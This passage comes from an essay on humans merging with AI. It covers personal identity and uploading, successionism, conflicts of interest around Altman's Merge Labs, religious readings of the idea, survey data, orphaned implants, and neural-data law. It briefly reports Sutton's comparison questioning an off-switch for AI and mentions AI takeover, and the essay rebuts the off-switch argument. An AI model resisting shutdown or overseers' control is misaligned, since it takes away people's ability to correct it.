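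This gives someone a principled reason to accept the slow procedure and refuse the scan. But a ten-minute replacement would still fall somewhere in between, and many people find it hard to accept that they could partly survive. Chalmers raises another doubt. Whether a repaired ship is still the same ship seems partly a question about how we use words, but whether I will wake up after an operation does not.

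### Schneider's warning

All of these arguments assume that the new parts do exactly what the old ones did, but people who want to merge with AI want parts that do far more. Schneider (2019), in *The Future of the Mind*, imagines someone who gets a chip to improve her working memory, years later gets another that connects her to the internet, and keeps adding enhancements. Schneider asks, "At what point will you even be you?" On Kurzweil's figures, the machine part of such a person could be more than a thousand times larger than her brain within 17 years. Even on the psychological account, which is the most favorable to uploading, changing her memory and personality that much could break the continuity that makes her the same person.

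Schneider argues mainly against a view she calls patternism, which she attributes to Kurzweil and Bostrom. It holds that a person is the pattern of computation in her brain and survives wherever that pattern continues. Schneider replies in Nautilus that the android in *Mindscan* has Sullivan's pattern but is still not Sullivan. A patternist could add that a person must also follow an unbroken path through space and time. But Sullivan's path leads from the scanner to a colony on the moon, where the company sends its customers' originals to live out their days. The android is not on that path, so the added condition would rule out survival by scanning.

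Turner and Schneider add that a program is abstract, like an equation. It has no location and causes nothing, whereas a person's thoughts cause her to act at particular times and places.

An advocate can answer the point about programs by saying that a person is a running program, which is a process in a particular machine, with a location and effects. Schneider's point about unbroken paths counts against scanning, but gradual replacement could leave the path intact. Chalmers thinks a person could survive even a complete overhaul of her mind if each stage were reasonably continuous with the one before. People already go through something like this. A woman of 50 may remember almost nothing from age five and share none of the opinions she had then, but we have no doubt that she was that child.

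That reply may establish less than the customer wants. On Parfit's account, direct psychological connections weaken as changes add up, even if the chain never breaks. The being at the end could count as her and still have hardly any of the memories and attachments she hoped to keep.

Because philosophers disagree so much about personal identity, Turner and Schneider recommend "metaphysical humility". They want regulators to make sellers of brain enhancements disclose this debate, as drug companies must disclose medical risks. They also suggest counseling like that offered before genetic tests, and provisionally advise people to prefer biological enhancements to chips that replace brain tissue. Schneider herself is sometimes less cautious. She told Orbiter that living on as an upload was "hogwash", but nobody can know that if the right theory of identity is still in doubt. Still, healthy people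 have a life to lose, so a serious chance that uploading would end it is enough reason to refuse.

Someone who is already dying has much less to lose. Schneider mentions Kim Suozzi, a young neuroscience student with a brain tumor who had her brain frozen in case technology could one day restore her. The warning also hardly applies to implants like Arbaugh's, which record from the brain without replacing any of it. Schneider calls herself a transhumanist and told Orbiter that implants for people with Alzheimer's disease or paralysis "can't come fast enough".

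### From merged people to successors

On the no-self view, which has roots in Buddhism and David Hume's philosophy, there are thoughts and experiences but no person who has them, so there is no self to preserve. Schneider writes in Nautilus that someone who holds this view might still want to enhance, because they value intelligence and want their "successor" to have more of it. They would then be merging for the successor's benefit rather than to save themselves, a position close to successionism.

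Altman wrote that humans could either merge successfully with digital intelligence or serve as its "biological bootloader" and then fade away. But he introduced both outcomes by saying that we will be the first species "to design our own descendants". People care about their descendants but do not expect to live on as them, so if the merged beings are our descendants, the two outcomes are more alike than he suggests.

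The Google co-founder Larry Page has reportedly gone further. According to The Nation (2026), he sees digital minds as a natural and welcome stage in the evolution of the cosmos, and is almost sure that things will turn out well if people leave those minds free. He also imagines people merging with AI, in a future where many kinds of intelligence compete for resources and the best one wins. If the merged humans lost that competition, people who had merged in order to survive would consider it a disaster, while Page would apparently think that something better had won. Astral Codex Ten's *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024) quotes a report that Page called Musk a "specieist" at Musk's birthday party in 2015 for preferring humans to future digital life, and that Musk replied that he was indeed pro-human.

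Richard Sutton, who won the Turing Award, computer science's highest honor, compares AIs to children. He asks whether parents would want a button that turned off a child who did the wrong thing, and says he doesn't think there is "anything sacred about human DNA", according to Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*. The comparison is a good reason to treat AIs well if they turn out to be conscious, but not a reason for their makers to accept being killed by them, since nobody thinks parents owe that to their children.

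### Is a successful merger a form of extinction?

Émile Torres argues in Truthdig's *Sam Altman's Dangerous Singularity Delusions* that the merge Altman hopes for would itself end humanity. Altman wants people and superintelligence to form one team. Torres reasons that a superintelligence cannot become a biological human, so people would have to become digital. They would then no longer be *Homo sapiens*, and our species would be gone. Torres calls Altman's view "pro-extinctionist" because the merge is meant to prevent extinction but would cause it. Torres compares this to a surgeon's promise that a painful operation is the only way to ensure that the patient dies young.

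Some evidence suggests that Altman has this extreme kind of merger in mind. Truthdig quotes a 2016 interview in which he said of uploading brains to the cloud, "I'd love that", and reports that he later signed up with a start-up to have his brain digitized when he dies. However, his 2017 post also counts a close friendship with a chatbot as a form of merging, which would leave everyone human. In 2016 he said that without any merge, either we would enslave the AI or it would enslave us. Truthdig attributes a different view to him, that people who refuse to merge will be enslaved. By 2025 he expected many people to go on living much as before.

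Transhumanists themselves define a posthuman as a being "no longer unambiguously human by our current standards", a phrase that *The Personal Identity Dilemma for Transhumanism* (2024) quotes from their list of frequently asked questions. They disagree with Torres, however, about whether losing the species would be a tragedy.

Paleontologists call it pseudoextinction when a species disappears by evolving into another, so that its line continues. If everyone freely chose gradual replacement and survived it, *Homo sapiens* would end without a single death. If many people declined and lived on comfortably, the species would not end at all. But if Schneider's worry is justified and replacement kills the person, Torres's charge would be literally true. People would have paid for a procedure that killed them, and the merged civilization would consist of billions of replicas who sincerely believed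 they had survived.

The fate of those who refused to merge matters too. The Nation quotes Kurzweil as saying that anyone who chooses not to upgrade "won't be around for very long to influence the debate". Torres also doubts that the billionaires who controlled the technology would let most people in. A merger that people had to join, or could not afford to join, could therefore end humanity even if everyone who merged survived.

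Advocates answer that our capacities for love and understanding matter more than our species or biology. Kurzweil defines people as beings that expand how they think. On this view, a being that was conscious, curious and fond of its friends would carry on what was best in us, whatever it was made of. The idea resembles Parfit's view that being the same person matters less than the psychological connections that usually go with it. The advocates' view is plausible up to a point, since few people would think that a kind and intelligent alien mattered less because it had no human DNA.

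But relation R connects particular people to their own futures. Dave wants to see his daughter grow up, and a galaxy full of curious digital beings would not give him that unless one of them continued his life. A merger that people survived could preserve them as well as the qualities that advocates admire, while succession would preserve only the qualities.

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, would be more willing to accept AI successors to humanity if they were conscious, existed as separate individuals and cared about art and philosophy. He doubts that these qualities would carry over by default. Any intelligent system would have a use for physics, for example, but music might exist only because of quirks in how human brains developed.

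Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) argues that we need a "new humanism" before the successionists win. It opens with Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, saying he wants AI to be a tool for human flourishing. Page might call that goal specieist. In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander tests that accusation by imagining a fleet of aliens on its way to kill us and take the Earth. The aliens might be conscious and have hopes and dreams, but Alexander thinks even Page would want to stop them. Wanting to survive their attack would not make us prejudiced against them. Alexander says he would be most willing to accept being replaced by AI if it did not replace us by force. A merger would meet that condition if people could decline it and still live well, but Kurzweil's warning to those who don't upgrade suggests that he does not expect them to have that choice.

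## Who makes the argument, and who would gain from it?

Several of the best-known people who predict a merger could profit from one. Musk founded the AI company xAI and Neuralink, while Altman runs OpenAI and co-founded Merge Labs. Larry Page recruited Kurzweil to Google in 2012, and Kurzweil now advises Subsense. Other advocates have nothing to sell and want to live longer or think better. The earliest advocates relied on military money.

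### Funders and believers

The US Air Force supported Licklider's 1960 paper and Engelbart's 1962 report, and it had good reason to want a partnership between people and computers. In SAGE, its air-defense system, computers processed the radar data but officers at screens had to decide what to intercept. No machine could then replace those officers, so the Air Force needed machines that could help them decide faster. Military interest has continued. In 2017 DARPA (formerly ARPA) awarded Paradromics up to $18 million to develop a high-bandwidth link to the brain. Military interest may help explain why speed matters so much in the argument for merging, though civilians can benefit from speed too.

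Transhumanists have a different motive. The biologist Julian Huxley popularized the word "transhumanism" in a 1957 essay, in which he hoped the human species could transcend itself. In 1998, Bostrom and another philosopher, David Pearce, founded the World Transhumanist Association. Its members wanted longer lives and better minds, and few of them stood to make money from either. Even Kurzweil's motives are partly personal. He was 22 when his father died, and he has kept his father's letters and records in the hope that a computer can one day re-create him.

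Some advocates enjoy the work itself. In *Why I'm leaving OpenAI to build telepathy*, Bashkansky (2026) says she left in July to join Conduit, a start-up trying to turn thoughts into text without surgery, because of the audacious vision, brilliant people and fun problems. She predicts that within a couple of years people will mainly use their thoughts to talk to AI, which will feel like "a natural, joyful extension of you". As a founding researcher she has a professional stake in that forecast, but she may also have joined because she already believed it.

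### Selling both the AI and the link to it

As AI improves, people who fear being overtaken have more reason to want a brain-computer interface, so a founder with a stake in both technologies can profit from the problem and the remedy. But Altman and Musk probably didn't invent the danger to sell the remedy, because both believed in it before they had their present interests. Altman published *The Merge* while OpenAI was still a nonprofit with nothing to sell, about eight years before it invested in Merge Labs. Musk founded Neuralink about seven years before xAI. Their interests do now give them less reason to question the belief.

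OpenAI has its own reasons to invest. It argued in its announcement that technology becomes more useful each time people gain a more direct way to express what they want. The investment could also give OpenAI control over customers, because a company that makes the interface can choose which AI model answers by default, much as a phone maker can choose the default search engine.

Altman's position is awkward because he runs OpenAI, which invested in Merge Labs, a company he co-founded. OpenAI says he did so "in a personal capacity", but does not say in its announcement whether he owns shares. *OpenAI invests in Merge Labs* (The Decoder) reports that the seed round raised $252 million and that the size of OpenAI's contribution is unknown. *OpenAI backs Sam Altman’s brain-computer interface startup Merge Labs* (Padmanabhan, 2026) describes an "increasingly circular web of deals" around OpenAI,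 which has also signed agreements with Helion and Oklo, two nuclear energy companies linked to Altman.

Such deals cause concern because the buyer's chief executive should want a low price, but he gains from a high one if he also owns part of the start-up. Suppose a founder owns 10 percent of a start-up, and another company he runs pays $50 million for new shares that make up 5 percent of it after the sale. The deal values the start-up at $1 billion, and the founder's holding, now 9.5 percent, is worth $95 million on paper. At half the price, his holding would be worth $47.5 million. Other investors in the same round provide some check on the price, unless they joined because of the buyer's reputation.

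In May 2026 Republican politicians raised this concern about Altman's other investments. Hindustan Times' *Sam Altman’s Business Dealings Under GOP Scrutiny Ahead of OpenAI’s IPO* reports that the House Oversight Committee asked OpenAI for documents about possible conflicts of interest, and that six state attorneys general asked the Securities and Exchange Commission to examine the possible conflicts. Both groups argued that OpenAI's deals with companies such as Helion could raise the value of Altman's investments. The attorneys general added that he has no direct equity in OpenAI, so his personal finances have only "limited alignment" with its success.

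OpenAI's chairman, Bret Taylor, testified that Altman had been "proactive and transparent" about his outside interests. Altman also recused himself from recent talks with Helion, though the employees who make the decision still know which companies their chief executive has invested in. His accusers are not entirely neutral either. The committee's chairman had supported Musk's work in government, and Musk, who was suing OpenAI at the time, competes with both OpenAI and Merge Labs. None of this shows that OpenAI paid too much for its share of Merge Labs. To judge that, outsiders would need to know the price, Altman's stake and who approved the deal.

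### "To augment and elevate people"

Altman wrote in a post on X on May 1, 2026 that OpenAI wants to augment people, not replace them. According to Neowin's *Sam Altman says OpenAI doesn't want to replace you with AI*, he also called "jobs doomerism" "likely long-term wrong" because people would find new and more fulfilling work. Torres contrasts the post with Altman's earlier writing, including a 2016 remark that "we need to level up humans" because our descendants will either conquer the galaxy or end consciousness in the universe.

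Taken literally, the statements are compatible. An advocate of merging could say that it elevates people more than anything else, and that nobody who survives it has been replaced. The May post is therefore less of a reversal than it looks. It is also less reassuring, because it leaves open how far the elevation should go and whether people could refuse it.

But Altman's emphasis has changed. In March, Fortune (2026) reports, he predicted that chief executives, presidents and top scientists would eventually be unable to do their jobs without relying heavily on AI. In May he said he was "delighted to be wrong" about how quickly AI would eliminate white-collar jobs (Small, 2026, *Sam Altman Warned AI Could Lead to a ‘Jobs Apocalypse’*). In July Torres called on "Team Human" to resist the merge. By September Altman was calling OpenAI "unapologetically on Team Humanity" (Free Press Journal, *'We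 Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*). In November he and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, rejected a gradual handover of control to AI. Altman said, "I don't want to be a Labrador" (Business Today, *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*).

On November 30 Altman and Brockman went further in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, calling for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. In an accompanying post, reproduced in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), Altman says the limits can rise as confidence in safety increases and "as human capabilities grow".

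That last condition could give merging a new purpose. In 2017 Altman thought people might need to merge because nobody could stop AI from surpassing them. If society instead limited AI to some multiple of human ability, an interface that doubled human ability would also double the limit. Someone who founded both an AI company and an interface company could then gain twice. Altman's post doesn't mention implants, and human capabilities could also grow through education or ordinary software. But anyone who sets such a limit will have to decide whether to count the abilities people gain from machines.

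It is hard to tell how much these statements reflect a change of mind. They came during a year of layoffs, security failures and preparations to sell OpenAI's shares to the public, all of which gave Altman reason to sound reassuring. Actions that require a sacrifice are better evidence than posts. OpenAI says it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September at a "real competitive cost", which suggests that its concern about control is more than public relations. The pause is weaker evidence of whether Altman still wants people to merge with AI.

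### Is the merger a religious idea?

In *The Religion of Technology* (1997), the historian David Noble traced Western enthusiasm for technology to medieval Christianity. From about the ninth century, he argued, some Christians came to see the practical arts as a way to recover the perfection that Adam lost in the Fall. Noble followed this hope through Francis Bacon to spaceflight, genetic engineering and AI, where he found researchers who longed to free the mind from the body. His case is persuasive for people who described their own work in religious terms, but weaker for engineers who never did, because someone can dislike the prospect of death without getting that feeling from medieval Christianity.

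Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, made a narrower comparison in his 2008 article *Apocalyptic AI*. He found that Moravec and Kurzweil resemble ancient Jewish and Christian writers who expected the end of the world. Both groups feel alienated from the present world, look forward to a perfect one, and think people will need new bodies to live in it. This last belief closely resembles the idea of uploading. But Geraci's evidence comes mostly from a few popular authors, so it reveals little about the surgeons and engineers who make implants for paralyzed people. Kurzweil seems comfortable with the comparison. Fisher and Severini report that he answered "Not yet" when a documentary maker asked him whether God exists.

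In *The AI Apocalypse*, Thelot (2026) builds on Geraci and compares warnings about AI with the stages of an apocalyptic story: a flawed world, prophecy, tribulation, mortal danger, rescue and utopia. Thelot concludes that such warnings matter more as expressions of ancient anxieties than for policy. But a warning can fit this story and still be true. One of Thelot's own examples of a rescue is scientists deflecting an asteroid, and asteroids do strike the Earth. Thelot also mentions a list of more than 200 predicted dates for the end of the world. The list is a good reason to distrust anyone who names a date, but it could never include a correct prediction of human extinction, because nobody would be left to update it.

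Thelot makes a better point about who "gets to be saved". A religious apocalypse divides people into the saved and the damned, and a merger might divide them by whether they could pay. In *Insidious Imaginaries*, Grba (2025) similarly doubts that technology companies would share their privileges with everyone after the singularity. Grba's other criticisms, such as the suggestion that engineers' taste for science fiction may be a sign of emotional immaturity, are less convincing.

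### A shared ideology, or shared hopes and fears?

In *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres argue that a political ideology drives the race to build human-level AI. Their acronym covers transhumanism and six other movements, including singularitarianism, effective altruism (which tries to do the most good with the resources available) and longtermism (which gives great moral weight to the distant future). They point to the movements' shared members, ideas and donors, and to their roots in eugenics. Huxley, for example, was president of the British Eugenics Society.

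They provide good evidence that these movements are connected, but weaker evidence that the movements share one ideology. Some effective altruists campaign to slow AI down, while Kurzweil expects to be better off the sooner it comes. Torres answers that the "doomers" who fear AI and the "accelerationists" who want it quickly disagree about how to reach a digital future, but nearly all expect one. That may be true of many leading figures, but people can also fear superintelligence because they want ordinary humans to survive. Huxley's support for eugenics can't show whether a paralyzed man should have an implant, but it is a reason to ask whose bodies and minds an enhancement program would treat as inferior.

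Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal looked for patterns in what people imagine about AI. For *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality* (2019), they examined about 300 works of fiction and nonfiction and found four hopes, each paired with a fear:

| Hope | Fear |
|---|---|
| Immortality: AI lets people live much longer | Inhumanity: people lose what made them human |
| Ease: machines free people from work | Obsolescence: nobody needs people anymore |
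| Gratification: machines satisfy people's desires | Alienation: people prefer machines to one another |
| Dominance: AI gives its owners power | Uprising: AI turns on its owners |

The merger belongs mainly in the first row. Schneider asks whether a customer would still be herself, which is the fear that corresponds to Kurzweil's hope. Cave and Dihal argue that the balance between hope and fear depends on whether people believe they will stay in control. The works they examined were mostly Western, and a survey of stories can't establish which outcome is more likely. But it helps explain why one speaker can describe the same technology as both a rescue and a threat.

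### Where an idea came from and whether it is true

An idea can be true even if it has religious roots or its proponents stand to profit from it. Georges Lemaître, a Catholic priest, proposed that the universe began from a single "primeval atom". Some physicists disliked his theory partly because it sounded like the creation story, but later observations supported it.

Motives matter more when we have to take someone's word. Neuralink has an interest in selling implants, which is a good reason to want independent measurements of its users' speed. Buterin lays out the steps of his argument for merging so that anyone can check them, and the argument would be no better or worse if he owned a brain-implant company. Critics of AI have motives too, so rejecting arguments because of motive alone would rule out both sides. Fisher and Severini quote the investor Marc Andreessen, who divides the pessimists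 into "naive ideologues" and "self-interested opportunists" seeking rules that would keep out competitors.

In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) examine where arguments diverge and leave motives aside. They used language models to break down what guests on 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast said about AI, then compared optimists with pessimists. On existential risk, about 40 percent of the basic disagreements concerned causes, 26 percent forecasts, 19 percent present facts and 11 percent values. On jobs, nearly half concerned forecasts. Altman and the investor Ray Dalio, for instance, both expected AI to eliminate jobs, but disagreed about whether the gains would spread and whether displaced workers would recover without government help.

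Merging was not one of the topics, and guests on one podcast don't represent everyone. Language models also sorted the arguments, although two human reviewers had no objection to 196 of the 200 they checked. If the pattern applies to the merger debate, evidence about implants and human-machine teams could settle more of it than appeals to values. But speakers with something to gain have the most freedom when they make forecasts, because nobody can check them yet. Koçak and colleagues make no claim about why their speakers believe what they say, so their results don't rule out self-interest.

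### Do healthy people want brain implants?

For *AI and Human Enhancement* (2022), the Pew Research Center asked 10,260 American adults in November 2021 about computer chips in the brain that would let people "far more quickly and accurately process information". Thirteen percent thought widespread use would be a good idea for society, 56 percent thought it would be a bad idea, and 31 percent were unsure. Twenty percent said they would definitely or probably want such a chip themselves, and 78 percent said they would not.

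In the same survey, most respondents favored brain chips for medical uses, with 77 percent favoring chips that would help paralyzed people move and 64 percent favoring chips to treat mental decline in old age. Roughly six in ten said enhancement would be more acceptable if users could turn the effects on and off, and just over half said the same if it required no surgery. A device like the one Merge Labs hopes to build might therefore meet less resistance than Neuralink's.

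In a 2016 Pew survey, 32 percent said they would want a chip that greatly improved a healthy person's concentration and ability to process information. Pew asked different questions in the two surveys, so we can't conclude that interest fell from 32 to 20 percent. But the results don't support Phoenix's prediction that people will come to accept brain chips as they did smartphones. He could still be right, because both surveys took place before ChatGPT and Neuralink's first human implant, and respondents were judging a product that nobody had used. Asking the same question every few years would test his prediction better.

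### When the maker leaves

A person who has merged with a company's product also depends on the company. More than 350 people received a retinal implant from Second Sight, which gave blind users crude vision. *Their Bionic Eyes Are Now Obsolete and Unsupported* (Strickland and Harris, 2022) reports that the company stopped making its main implant in 2019 and laid off most of its staff in 2020, leaving users without reliable repairs or replacement parts. One user, Ross Doerr, needed a brain scan but could not get the company to tell him whether it would be safe with his implant.

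Rita Leggett, who had severe epilepsy, joined an Australian trial in 2010 of an implant that warned her when a seizure was likely. The warnings let her take medicine in time, and she gained the confidence to go out alone. Then the manufacturer, NeuroVista, ran out of money, and she had to have the device removed, although she and her husband had offered to mortgage their house to buy it. Gilbert, Ienca and Cook tell her story in *How I became myself after merging with a computer* (2023), and argue that removing such a device against a person's wishes may violate their human rights.

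Leggett felt that the device had become part of her, so her case is probably the best real example of the moral consequences that Clark and Chalmers expected from an extended mind. But when Gilbert's team interviewed six participants in the trial for an earlier study, *Embodiment and Estrangement*, they found that the device strengthened some people's sense of self and control while causing others severe distress.

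Both companies ran out of money, as many start-ups do, and neither set out to abandon anyone. A regulator could require manufacturers to put money aside for support before they sell implants. If support cost $5,000 a year for each of 1,000 users, 20 years of it would cost $100 million, as much as a large funding round. The requirement would make implants more expensive and delay some of them, but without it the risk stays with patients, who are least able to bear it. Publishing a failed company's designs would cost less, though someone would still have to make the parts.

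### Price and pressure

Second Sight's implant cost about $150,000 before surgery. Prices may fall, as they did for phones, but surgeons' time doesn't get cheaper as chips do. Merge Labs plans to restore lost abilities in patients before moving on to enhancement, according to Padmanabhan. Public or private insurance may pay for restoring abilities, but healthy buyers would probably have to pay for enhancement themselves.

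People who can afford an implant may also feel that they have to get one. Suppose 100 people compete for 10 jobs, and an implant reliably improves performance on the hiring test. The first 10 people to get one take all the jobs. Once everyone has one, all 100 have had brain surgery to compete for the same 10 jobs. They might get other benefits, such as remembering more of what they read. But the more of the benefit that comes from beating others, the more they lose when everyone gets an implant, even though getting one was a sensible choice for each person.

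Lawmakers can forbid the most direct pressure to get an implant. In 2006, long before employers could have required a brain chip, Wisconsin banned employers and others from requiring anyone to have a microchip implanted. Such a ban would not help someone whose boss never mentions implants but always promotes the people who have them, because that person could legally decline an implant but would hurt their career by doing so.

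### Who owns the brain data?

Bashkansky imagines a morning in 2027 when she wears a headband that sends her thoughts to an AI agent every ten seconds. While she makes coffee, she briefly thinks of a job candidate she is meeting for lunch the next day, and the agent starts updating a chart to show the candidate. She finds this magical. The headband would also give a company a continuous record of what was on her mind, including things she had not decided to say.

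Companies already sell simpler headsets, and the best-known court case about them comes from Chile. In 2021 Chile amended its constitution to require special protection for brain activity and information drawn from it. Guido Girardi, a former senator who had promoted the amendment, bought a headset from the American company Emotiv. He couldn't access his own recordings, which Emotiv kept on its servers, without a paid license. He sued, and in August 2023 the Supreme Court ordered Emotiv to delete his data and told the health and customs authorities to examine the device. The court held that Emotiv needed specific consent to use his data for research, even in anonymous form.

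The ruling shows that a court can enforce such a right against a foreign company, but Chilean judgments apply only to the case at hand. Deleting one man's recordings is also fairly easy, but if a company has already trained a decoder on them, removing what the decoder learned is much harder. Start-ups like Conduit, which is collecting large amounts of neural data to train on, have a strong interest in how courts treat decoders that have already been trained.

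In the United States, Colorado and California added neural data to their privacy laws in 2024. Colorado's law covers the data only when a company uses or intends to use it to identify someone, so it might not apply to a company that only wants to know a user's mood. California's law has no such condition, but it excludes anything a company infers from other kinds of information, so a mood guessed from the user's typing would not count as neural data.

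UNESCO's member states adopted a broader *Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology* in November 2025. It calls for strong protection of neural data and explicit consent to its use, warns against using neurotechnology to monitor employees, and advises against nonmedical use in children and adolescents. The recommendation isn't binding, so its effect depends on what each government does.

Consent will be harder to define for an interface that people wear all day. Girardi could at least tell when he was recording himself. Bashkansky's imagined user consents once, when she turns on automatic sending, and the device then sends thoughts she has not had yet. Asking her to approve each thought would protect her better, but Jiang points out that she could do that only at her own pace.
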